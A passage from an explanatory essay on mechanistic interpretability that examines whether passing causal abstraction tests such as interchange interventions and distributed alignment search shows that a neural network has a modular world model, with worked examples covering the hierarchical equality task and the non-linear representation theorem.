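# Does passing causal abstraction tests show that a neural network has a modular world model?

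## What the test measures and what "modular" can mean

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. Training sets the fixed numbers, called weights, and each run on an input produces temporary ones, called activations. Nobody writes down the procedure that results, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Causal abstraction, one of the theories behind this work, gives conditions under which a simple causal description of a system is a faithful simplification of a detailed one. Researchers have also used it on weather patterns and brains. To apply it to a network, a researcher writes down a short algorithm, picks parts of the network that might hold the algorithm's variables, and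 copies the contents of those parts from one run into another. The network passes if its output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Saying that a network has a model of its situation with a separate part for each variable is a stronger claim than saying it passes the test. Whether the stronger claim follows from a pass depends on what a world model is, what the copying measures, and which of several meanings of "modular" is used.

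### World models, and why anyone looks inside for them

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, a world model predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. Interpretability researchers often use the term in a weaker sense, for internal variables that stand for features of the situation a network is processing and that the network uses to produce its output. Causal abstraction tests bear on this weaker sense.

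*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a precise definition. It splits the network into a first half $f_1$, which turns inputs into activations, and a second half $f_2$, which turns activations into outputs. The activations contain a world model if some simple function, typically a linear one, can read the relevant feature of the world from them. Three further conditions rule out trivial cases. No equally simple function may read the feature from the raw input (the model is then "learned") or from the output ("emergent"), and the feature as read from the activations must determine some aspect of the output ("causal"). The paper imagines a robot vacuum cleaner whose controller receives camera images, sends motor commands, and in between represents the robot's position on a floor plan. A real example is a neuron in a network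 trained to continue Amazon reviews. Its activation tracked the reviewer's sentiment, and when researchers fixed it at zero or one, the network wrote negative or positive text, respectively. The definition doesn't require two features to be represented in separate places, since a simple function can read both from the same mixed activations.

An older tradition infers that a system has a model from its success alone, without examining its internals. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) discusses it alongside a stricter result from control theory, the internal model principle. According to this principle, under suitable hypotheses, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates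 them. The 1970 slogan overstates the theorem because, as *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out, the theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". That paper's own replacement theorem covers every good regulator, but the model may be trivial, and whether the regulator has one depends on how an outside observer chooses to interpret its states.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, have the sharpest modern version. Their agent takes a goal and a history and returns an action, in an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another. Goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, and the agent's chance of reaching any of them is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. The proof offers the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Because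 the agent is competent, its choice reveals which goal is likelier to succeed, and enough such choices pin down the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a coin-flip transition ($P = 0.5$) and an optimal agent that handles 51 sub-goals in a row, the bound is 0.1. For agents competent only at goals one step away, there is provably no informative bound.

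The procedure uses only what the agent would do, not its activations, so a lookup table with the same policy would "contain" the same world model. Li and colleagues, by contrast, decline to credit a lookup table for tic-tac-toe with a model of the game. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) narrows what behaviour certifies to particular transitions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to describing the agent's internals. It shows that an agent with low average regret on families of prediction tasks must have a memory that separates the situations those tasks distinguish, which is a much weaker property than having one part per feature.

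Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that theorems such as Conant and Ashby's and Richens and Everitt's (2024) put no restriction on the mapping between the agent's states and the model, and leave open how those states show up in the agent. The 2025 theorem has the same gap. Causal abstraction tests are meant to fill it by requiring the researcher to choose a place in the network and intervene on it.

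### The hierarchical equality task

The standard small example is a puzzle from comparative psychology. The input is four objects, $(w, x, y, z)$, and the answer is True if the two pairs show the same relation, that is, if both pairs match or both pairs differ:

$$(w = x) = (y = z).$$

So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, while (A, B, C, C) is False. Humans and chimpanzees have solved versions of this task, but pigeons have not. Some psychologists have argued that the task requires a symbolic mind.

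The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. L records whether the left pair matches, R records whether the right pair matches, and the answer is whether L equals R. Written this way, the algorithm is a causal model. A causal model is a set of variables, each with its possible values and a *mechanism*, a function that fixes its value given the values of others. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. On the input (A, B, C, C), L is false, R is true and the answer is False. If an intervention sets L to true and changes nothing else, the answer becomes True. A neural network is also a very large causal model, whose variables are neurons and whose mechanisms are weighted sums passed through a simple non-linear function.

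Accuracy on the task cannot show whether a network uses L and R. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compares this algorithm with two others that also solve the task perfectly. One represents only L and leaves the rest for the last step. The other stores only the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step.

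### Swaps, and how to score them

An interchange intervention, or swap, can distinguish such rivals. The researcher runs the network on a base input but sets part of its internal state to the value that part takes on a source input. For example, the base input might be (A, A, B, C), whose answer is False, and the source input (D, E, F, F), whose left pair differs. If some set of neurons holds L, copying its activations from the source run into the base run should make the network behave as though the left pair differed. The right pair already differs, so the output should change to True. The researcher doesn't need to know how the network encodes "differ", because the activations are copied directly from the source run.

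With (D, D, F, G) as the source, the left pair matches in both the source and the base, so swapping L should leave the answer at False. If the neurons instead held the identity of the first object, the network would compare D with A, find that they differ, and answer True.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the output that the algorithm gives under the matching swap. For a set $D$ of combinations of a base $b$ and sources $s_1, \dots, s_k$, one source for each swapped variable,

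$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k)\,\in\, D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{\text{swap}}(b; s_1,\dots,s_k) = A_{\text{swap}}(b; s_1,\dots,s_k)\,\big],$$

where $N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With $k \geq 2$ this scores a joint swap, in which two or more variables each receive a value from their own source. If base and sources are all the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. The choice of $D$ therefore matters, and so does the baseline. Suppose a network solves the task and left pairs match half the time. A site with no influence whatever on the output then scores 50%, because half of the swaps would have changed nothing anyway.

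IIA is a graded stand-in for an exact relation, constructive abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define in two parts. First comes an alignment: each variable of the algorithm gets its own non-empty set of low-level variables, no two of these sets overlap, and a leftover set holds everything the algorithm ignores. For each set, a map translates its activations into a value of the corresponding variable. The second part is a consistency condition. Write $\tau$ for the translation of states and $\omega$ for the translation of interventions. Then for every low-level intervention $i$ that the alignment covers,

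$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(N_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

In words, intervening on the network and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting the intervention and then running the algorithm.

A network small enough to check by hand shows the definition at work. Geiger, Harding and Icard sketch one in which each object is 0 or 1. Four units in the first hidden layer hold $w-x$, $x-w$, $y-z$ and $z-y$, with negative numbers replaced by zero. Later units combine these into

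$$\big|\,|w-x| - |y-z|\,\big| - 0.99\,|w-x| - 0.99\,|y-z|,$$

again with negatives replaced by zero. The result is 0 if the two relations agree and 0.01 if they do not. L gets the first two units, R gets the other two, and each variable is true when its two units are equal; the units in the second hidden layer go into the leftover set. On the base (0, 0, 1, 0) the output is 0.01, for "different". Copy L's two units from the source (1, 0, 1, 1) and they change from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the expression turns negative, and the output drops to 0, for "same", as the algorithm requires. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues handcrafted a larger version for three shapes. It has 81 possible inputs, which makes 6,561 base–source pairs for a swap of one variable and 531,441 triples for a joint swap, and their code confirms that the abstraction is exact.

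Trained networks are less neatly organized. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found L and R in one only after using an alignment map to re-express its activations in new coordinates. Their map was a rotation, which distributed alignment search (DAS) learns by gradient descent.

### A swap tests values, not the machinery behind them

In these tests, the researcher overwrites a state and runs the rest of the network, without examining the weights that computed the state. Consider the network again as two halves that meet at the swapped site. The first half affects IIA only through the activations it produces for the base and for each source. If its weights were replaced with any others that produced the same activations, every swap at that site would have the same result. The score would therefore be the same whether separate blocks of weights computed L and R, every weight helped compute both, or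 a lookup table supplied the activations.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of this as a strength of the method. Causal dependencies between groups of neurons need not reappear as dependencies between the algorithm's variables, so a fully connected network can have an abstraction with only a few arrows. The paper's example is a network that adds three numbers, $x+y+z$, with a site that holds $x+y$. The activations at the site may depend on $z$, and even correlate with it, yet the site acts purely as $x+y$ when its activations are swapped. This is useful for explanation because it allows a simpler picture, but it is a reason for caution about inferring modularity, since the sparse diagram describes the algorithm and the network's wiring may look nothing like it.

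A swap can also leave open where the network does the computation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from Google, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". One site passed perfectly as the variable "the first word entails the second". But a second search, within that site, split it almost perfectly into the identity of one word and the identity of the other, so later layers still had to compare the two words. Their equality network also got a perfect or near-perfect score on the first test, but the same kind of split failed, which is good evidence that the network represented "these two match" as a value of its own.

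The most extreme case is a circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard built for the purpose, with two intermediate gates. Gate $D_1$ computes whether the left pair matches. Gate $D_2$ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. No gate computes whether the right pair matches. Nothing reads $D_1$, so swapping it alone never changes the output. But a researcher can describe the two gates in new coordinates, with L as $D_1$ and R as "$D_1$ equals $D_2$". This re-description is invertible. When the researcher swaps L and converts back, the conversion sets $D_2$ to the answer that the algorithm would give. The output copies $D_2$, so every swap succeeds. The algorithm's last step, comparing L with R, takes place in the researcher's conversion.

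Geiger, Harding and Icard grant that one might feel strongly that this circuit does not implement the algorithm. They are still inclined to count it as an implementation in a minimal sense, because the algorithm does tell a researcher how to control the circuit, and they put the intuition down to what people want from a good explanation: that it predict behaviour on new inputs. That is a defensible use of the word "implement". It does mean that "implements the algorithm" and "has parts that do what the algorithm's parts do" are separate claims, and the second is the one that people usually have in mind when they talk of a modular world model. (With no limit on the map, they add, Sutter and colleagues have proved that the trick extends to nearly any network and any algorithm.)

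### Four senses of "modular"

The word covers at least four properties, and a network can have some without the others.

*Localization* means that a variable's value is stored in an identifiable set of neurons or subspace. In the equality task, one could point to where the network stores L. *Isolation* means that changing one variable's site leaves the other variables unchanged, so overwriting L does not affect R. Both properties concern the network's states, and swaps can in principle provide evidence about them. *Separate mechanisms* means that different parts of the network compute different variables. In the equality task, different weights would compare $w$ with $x$ and $y$ with $z$. *Reuse* means that the same part does the same job in new combinations and tasks, as when one routine compares any pair of objects, wherever the pair appears. These last two properties concern weights and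 unfamiliar circumstances, so swapping a single site on familiar inputs does not test them directly.

The theory has its own definition of modularity, which is easily confused with these. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues propose calling a set of variables "modular features" if an invertible change of coordinates produces them and interventions on them obey two laws. Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first. They describe such features as having distinct mechanisms, but a mechanism in this theory is just the function that fixes a variable's value, so every variable produced by a change of coordinates has one by definition. In the two-gate circuit, R has a mechanism of this kind, although no gate computes R. The definition guarantees that interventions combine predictably, which is closest to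 isolation, but it doesn't specify which weights do what.

The handcrafted network for 0s and 1s has the first three properties but lacks reuse. L and R have their own units, overwriting one pair of units leaves the other unchanged, and separate weights feed each pair. But while the algorithm applies the same equality function to both input pairs, the network has two copies of the comparison, each with its own weights, so correcting a fault in one would not change the other.

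Small trained networks can end up the same way. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add two pairs of numbers modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each pair. They then froze the weights and learned a mask for each sum that kept only the weights needed for it. A single adder could have handled both sums, but the masks barely overlapped. When the researchers deleted every weight needed for the first sum, a feedforward network's accuracy on that sum fell to 20% on average, but it still got the second sum right 94% of the time. For an LSTM, which processes its input in steps, the figures were 2% and 100%. The feedforward network had received the pairs one at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both. In a companion experiment, networks did addition and multiplication using shared input and output units.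 These networks shared more weights near the inputs and outputs than in between, and the researchers concluded that sharing depended more on where the numbers came in and went out than on whether the operation was the same.

They worked at the level of weights because, they argue, units can be mere "wires" that carry a result, and two computations may share a wire even though different weights perform them. The same reasoning applies to swaps, which exchange what is on the wire. At a site that holds the first sum, a swap would have the same outcome whether the network had one adder or two.

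## Separate neurons versus separate directions

Before swapping the value of one part of a network, a researcher has to decide what counts as a part. In early causal abstraction tests, researchers made the obvious choice and assigned each variable its own group of neurons. The parts can also be directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of neurons, and the same network can fail a test with neurons as the parts but pass it with directions.

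### A network that fails by neuron and passes by direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduce the problem with a network that one can check by hand. It computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, $V_1$ and $V_2$, which simply store the two inputs, and it answers True if both are true. The network has two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ \approx 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2,$$
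$$h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ \approx 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and answers True if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 0 for the input (0, 0), 0.60 for (0, 1), 1.28 for (1, 0) and 1.88 for (1, 1), so the network is right every time.

Suppose we assign $V_1$ to $h_1$ and $V_2$ to $h_2$, and swap $V_1$ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). Both variables in the algorithm are then true, so the output should be True. In the network, $h_1$ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the network outputs False. The sum lacks the 0.34 that $x_1$ adds to $h_2$ in the source, because the swap left $h_2$ at its base value, where $x_1$ is 0.

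This is the only failure among the 16 combinations of base and source for $V_1$, and $V_2$ also has exactly one failure. The neuron-by-neuron assignment therefore has an IIA of 15/16, or 94%, compared with 75% for a site with no influence on the output. Exact abstraction requires every swap to succeed, so a single failure rules it out.

Rotating the hidden layer back by 20° gives two new coordinates:

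$$y_1 = h_1\cos 20^\circ + h_2\sin 20^\circ = x_1, \qquad y_2 = -h_1\sin 20^\circ + h_2\cos 20^\circ = x_2.$$

If the researcher repeats the swap with $y_1$ instead of $h_1$, the source supplies $y_1 = 1$ and the base supplies $y_2 = 1$. These values correspond to $h_1 = 0.60$ and $h_2 = 1.28$, which sum to 1.88, and the network answers True. Both neurons changed although the researcher swapped only one variable. Every other swap works too, because combining $y_1$ from one input with $y_2$ from another always gives a hidden state that some input would produce without intervention.

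Both neurons in this network are polysemantic, meaning each helps represent several unrelated concepts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues trace the observation of such neurons to connectionist research in the 1980s, and say that perhaps the simplest case is one where a rotation separates the concepts.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues call the failure by neuron "spurious" because the choice of coordinates was arbitrary. They are right about this network, in which $h_1$ and $h_2$ have no special status. It applies no non-linear function to its hidden neurons, so if one rotated the hidden layer and adjusted the weights on either side to compensate, the network would compute the same function with different "neurons".

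Most networks apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, for example by replacing negative values with zero. Rotating the activations and then removing negative values gives a different result from doing these steps in the reverse order, so the neurons at such a site differ from other directions. Interpretability researchers say that the site has a privileged basis. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, the feed-forward blocks apply a non-linear function to each of their neurons, but the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output, has no such function of its own.

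In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Sets of neurons inside the feed-forward blocks were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates from those blocks' outputs. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 of these neurons accounted for the behaviour almost perfectly. So researchers lose little by giving up on single coordinates in the residual stream, but inside the feed-forward blocks, single neurons are worth trying before other directions.

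### How distributed alignment search works

In the conjunction network, we know the correct angle in advance. In a trained network, we have to search for it, and DAS does this by gradient descent, which is also how networks are trained.

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a site with $n$ neurons whose activations form a vector $h$, and a number of dimensions for each variable.
2. An orthogonal $n \times n$ matrix $R$ turns $h$ into new coordinates $Rh$. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, and its inverse is its transpose, so nothing gets lost or stretched. This matrix is the alignment map.
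3. The new coordinates fall into blocks: $Y_1$ for the first variable, $Y_2$ for the second, and so on, with a leftover block $Y_0$. The blocks are subspaces at right angles to one another.
4. A swap takes each variable's block from its own source and the leftover block from the base, then rotates back:

$$h' = R^{-1}\Big(\text{Proj}_{Y_0}\big(R\,h(b)\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\text{Proj}_{Y_j}\big(R\,h(s_j)\big)\Big).$$

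5. The rest of the network runs from $h'$. The loss compares its output with the output of the algorithm under the matching swap, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ to reduce the total:

$$\min_{R}\ \sum_{b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k}\text{CE}\big(A_{\text{swap}}(b;s_1,\dots,s_k),\ N^{R}_{\text{swap}}(b;s_1,\dots,s_k)\big).$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is low when the network assigns high probability to the algorithm's answer. A variable's subspace can point in any direction, so one neuron can contribute to several variables.

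Only $R$ changes. The network's weights stay frozen throughout, and so does the algorithm, which means that DAS cannot teach the network the task. It does use the algorithm's answers as targets, though, so a pass means that gradient descent found some rotation under which the swaps work. (In a random network with enough spare neurons it finds partial matches too, and non-linear maps give it far more room.)

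### Equality: a strong result with a weak comparison

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first used DAS on the hierarchical equality task, with networks of three hidden layers that solved the task perfectly for objects they had never seen. These are the scores for the algorithm with both L and R, taking the best setting at each layer:

| Alignment map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation learned by DAS | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
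| Nearest neuron-aligned map | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Brute-force search over neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons in which L and R were given 8 dimensions each, which together filled the layer. With two dimensions each, the score was still 0.97, and with one each it was 0.88. The training examples included swaps of both variables at once as well as swaps of only one. For the rival algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object, DAS scored near 0.50 in every layer. In layer 3, DAS scored near chance for both algorithms, presumably because the network has already merged the two comparisons into an answer, leaving no separate L to swap.

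The scores are the best of three runs and come from the data used to fit the rotation. This matters little, because a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 free parameters and the researchers fitted it on 640,000 examples.

The comparison with neurons is weaker than it looks, because the brute-force search tried only runs of adjacent neurons, and the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. That search scored 0.60. The table also reports a score of 0.73 for the nearest neuron-aligned map, made by rounding the learned rotation to one that only reorders neurons. An exhaustive search over neurons would therefore have scored at least 0.73.

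In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) repeated the experiment with a better search. They recorded how swapping each of the 48 hidden neurons changed the output, matched these effects to those of swapping L and R in the algorithm, and kept the neurons that matched best. Over ten runs, the selected neurons reached an average IIA of 0.993, compared with 0.997 for DAS. In the run they illustrate, six neurons were enough for one variable and five for the other.

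Two differences from the original test count against this result. The neuron tests swapped only one variable at a time, and they could move a neuron by more or less than the full difference between source and base. The second difference matters little in the illustrated run, where the strengths average exactly one full copy per neuron. The original finding about rotations still holds, but it no longer shows that equality networks need them, because a handful of neurons per relation does nearly as well in these networks.

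Directions do outperform neurons on other tasks. When Chang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to add four-bit numbers, neurons scored 0.77 to 0.79 for the carries and DAS scored 0.99. Results for Google's Gemma-2-2B on multiple-choice questions were mixed. For the position of the right answer, DAS scored 0.92 and the best selection of single coordinates scored 0.79. For the letter to print, the best selection scored 0.90, slightly higher than DAS at 0.87.

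### Entailment: when a perfect score hides two smaller variables

In their second experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, some with a negation. "Sitars" entails "instruments", but "the people are not playing sitars" does not entail "the people are not playing instruments". The algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the relation. In layer 9 of 12, at the position BERT uses for classification, DAS found a perfect alignment with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable. The nearest neuron-aligned map scored 0.51.

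A rotation in 768 dimensions has about 295,000 free parameters. The researchers trained this one on 24,000 examples and computed the reported score on the same examples. The perfect score is therefore weaker evidence than the equality network's score.

To split this site into its two words, the researchers froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace assigned to entailment. Its target was an algorithm whose variable was a word's identity, and the score was 0.97 to 0.98. They call the stored pair of words a "data structure".

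The first test could not have detected this. Suppose the site holds the pair (sitar, instrument). Copying its contents into another run replaces both words there. Later layers then compare the new pair, and the output changes just as it would if "entails" had replaced a stored "does not entail". In general, a site that stores $x$ will pass as a site for $f(x)$ whenever the rest of the network uses $x$ only to compute $f(x)$. A site can therefore get a perfect score for a variable that the network has not yet computed.

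The failed split in the equality network scored 0.50 to 0.51, which is chance, but a failure rules out only the split tested. In the handcrafted network for 0s and 1s, the tests can miss a difference between the two units for L and the algorithm's L. The units distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), which the algorithm's L does not do. They still don't hold the identity of the first object, since both are zero whenever the objects match.

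### The formal account of features

Causal abstraction originally assigned each variable its own set of neurons, which doesn't work for variables encoded as directions. In the conjunction network, setting $y_1$ to 1 adds $(1-x_1)\cos 20^\circ$ to $h_1$ and $(1-x_1)\sin 20^\circ$ to $h_2$. These amounts depend on the current input, and neither neuron is fixed at a constant. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore extend the theory in two steps.

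The first step redescribes the network. Let $F$ stand for all its mechanisms together, and let $\tau$ be any invertible map from states of the old variables to states of the new ones. Each new variable $X^*$ gets the mechanism

$$F_{X^*}(v^*) = \text{Proj}_{X^*}\Big(\tau\big(F(\tau^{-1}(v^*))\big)\Big).$$

To compute $X^*$, we translate the new state back into neurons, apply the network's own mechanisms, translate the result into the new coordinates, and read off the coordinate for $X^*$. This is called a bijective translation, and a DAS rotation is one example.

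The second step says which operations count as interventions on a separate component. An operation that rewrites mechanisms can do almost anything. "Flip this bit", for example, undoes itself when applied twice. Setting a bit behaves better, and obeys the two laws in the definition of modular features. With $i \circ j$ for doing $i$ and then $j$, they are

$$i \circ j = j \circ i \ \text{ for different variables}, \qquad i \circ j = j \ \text{ for the same variable}.$$

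A set of operations with this structure is an intervention algebra.

The definition of modular features is permissive. The paper proves that every bijective translation yields interventions that obey both laws, so the laws provide no basis for choosing between invertible maps. The neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$, which failed the test for the conjunction algorithm, are modular features, as are $y_1$ and $y_2$, which passed it. In one of the paper's examples, operations that set a single decimal digit of a stored integer also obey the laws, so the digits are separate features even though the model has a single variable for the whole number.

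Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues deliberately do not assume the linear representation hypothesis, the view that concepts correspond to directions, because they think it may exclude real structure. Small recurrent networks, for instance, can have "onion" representations that no rotation separates. The researchers treat the usefulness of a given division into features as a hypothesis to test by experiment. This is a reasonable way to set up a theory, but it means that evidence about how a network is built has to come from the swaps, not from the label "modular features".

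### Linear alignment since 2023

In the first version of DAS, researchers had to find the site and the number of dimensions by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions by learning where each variable's block of coordinates ends. The boundary starts out soft, so coordinates near it come partly from the base and partly from the source. It sharpens during training until every coordinate belongs to one side.

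The method was applied to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a task where it had to say "yes" only if a price fell between two given amounts. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Algorithms that check the price against the lower bound, or against both bounds separately, reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.85 or higher. Two other algorithms, one based on the midpoint of the range and the other on the range as a single unit, reached at most about 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation.

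By 2025, DAS was the standard for judging other methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested several interpretability methods in their benchmark, *MIB*, and found that DAS was the best of them at locating an algorithm's variables in language models. Sparse autoencoders re-express activations as a larger set of mostly inactive features, and these features did no better than plain neurons. DAS is trained to find a chosen variable and an autoencoder is not, so the comparison is partly between supervised and unsupervised learning. Later that year, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported that entries using non-linear functions brought substantial improvements in a competition built on the benchmark.

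Researchers still routinely use linear alignment. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), a paper on diagnosing causal abstractions, gives the usual reason, which is that swapping neurons assumes a variable is stored in a particular set of neurons, while networks often spread representations over many. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses DAS to test whether differences in number and differences in unit each influence a model's comparison of two quantities. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation.

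The sizes vary enormously. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) allows each syntactic variable a single direction $a$, so that a swap only moves the base activation along one line:

$$b' = b + \big((s-b)\cdot a\big)\,a.$$

At the other extreme, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit arithmetic. The learned regions took up 2,137 and 2,102 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions in the two versions of the model, just over half in each.

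### What survives when parts are directions

Directions can still localize a variable, but in a weaker sense that is a matter of degree. One direction among thousands is a definite location, but half of the residual stream hardly counts as one, because it rules out no more of the stream than it leaves. Researchers should therefore report the number of dimensions with any IIA score. In one run on Gemma, DAS needed 32 of 2,304 dimensions for the position of the right answer, while selections of single coordinates needed at least 512, so the rotation gave a much smaller location as well as a better score. Even a small location is not a separate part that someone could remove from the network. For example, deleting $h_1$ from the conjunction network makes it answer False to every input, whichever variable one meant to remove.

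The blocks are still isolated from each other at the intervention site because they are at right angles, so overwriting $Y_1$ doesn't change the coordinates in $Y_2$. This is equally true of a randomly chosen rotation, and it doesn't show what later layers do with the result. Isolation also assumes that the network's own directions are at right angles, but with superposition they overlap.

Passing a causal abstraction test does not support the claim that a network computes its variables with separate mechanisms. In the conjunction network, $y_1$ and $y_2$ each depend on both neurons and on all four weights that feed them. One could rewrite that network so that each variable had its own weights, but only because its hidden layer is linear. If each neuron applies its own non-linear function, rotating the neurons' inputs is no longer equivalent to rotating their outputs, and neurons that all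 mix both variables may jointly produce two separate directions. Passing is even further from showing that the network reuses mechanisms, because DAS fits a rotation to one site at a time.

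## How one network can pass for many algorithms

Distributed alignment search (DAS) considers only rotations as alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. With that much freedom, almost any network passes the test for almost any algorithm that solves its task, so a perfect score no longer distinguishes between algorithms. Some of this ambiguity remains even when researchers swap whole neurons without using a map.

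### A value that neither run contained

In the two-gate circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard built, $D_1$ is 1 if the left pair matches, and $D_2$, which the output copies, is 1 if the final answer is True. The researcher uses the coordinates

$$L = D_1, \qquad R = [D_1 = D_2],$$

and converts back with

$$D_1 = L, \qquad D_2 = [L = R],$$

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 1, 1) as the source:

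| Run | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | L | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source (1, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Base with $D_2$ copied from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base with R copied from the source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the source's R in place, both pairs count as matching, so the algorithm requires an output of 1. Copying the gate itself leaves the output at 0, but copying R in the new coordinates gives the required 1.

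But $D_2$ is 0 in both runs, so the 1 comes from the conversion formula, which compares the base's L with the source's R and writes the result into $D_2$. A rotation can also give a neuron a value that neither run contained, but only by adding parts of the two states.

No linear map on the two gates could make every swap succeed. When the two inputs exchange roles, the base is (1, 0, 1, 1), and copying R from (1, 1, 1, 0) makes both pairs count as different, so $D_2$ must again rise from 0 to 1. But with a linear map, a swap adds to the base state a fixed linear function of the difference between source and base. Exchanging the inputs reverses the sign of that difference, and therefore of the change in $D_2$, so $D_2$ cannot rise in both cases.

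### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm is an "input-restricted distributed abstraction" of any network, provided that the pair meets five assumptions (Theorem 1). "Distributed" means that the researcher may re-express each layer's activations with any invertible map. "Input-restricted" means that interventions use only values that some input, or some earlier swap, can produce. All interchange interventions meet this restriction, including joint swaps and swaps in several layers, so the theorem implies an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

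In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. Mathematicians call such a set countable. Texts and digital images qualify.
2. Every layer keeps the inputs apart, so two different inputs never lead to the same activations.
3. Every answer is within reach of every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
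4. The network is large enough for each variable of the algorithm to have its own neuron, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

None of these assumptions concerns how the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues also argue that the assumptions are mild. For example, they prove that a transformer with random initial weights satisfies the second with probability 1, as long as its weights and activations are exact real numbers. Layers that replace negative values with zero can in principle map different inputs to the same activations, but the researchers saw no such collisions in the small networks they tested.

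The proof depends on there being more real numbers than inputs. A countable set of inputs produces only countably many activation states in each layer, even with every possible swap included, so nearly all of the layer's space is unused. Sutter and colleagues use this fact to build the map in two stages.

Stage one covers the states that arise before anyone intervenes on the layer. The map gives each of these states new coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the whole state, like a serial number. In the equality task, the coordinates for L and R and all the leftover coordinates each hold a serial number for the current state. Different inputs produce different states, so the serial number determines the input, and the input determines L.

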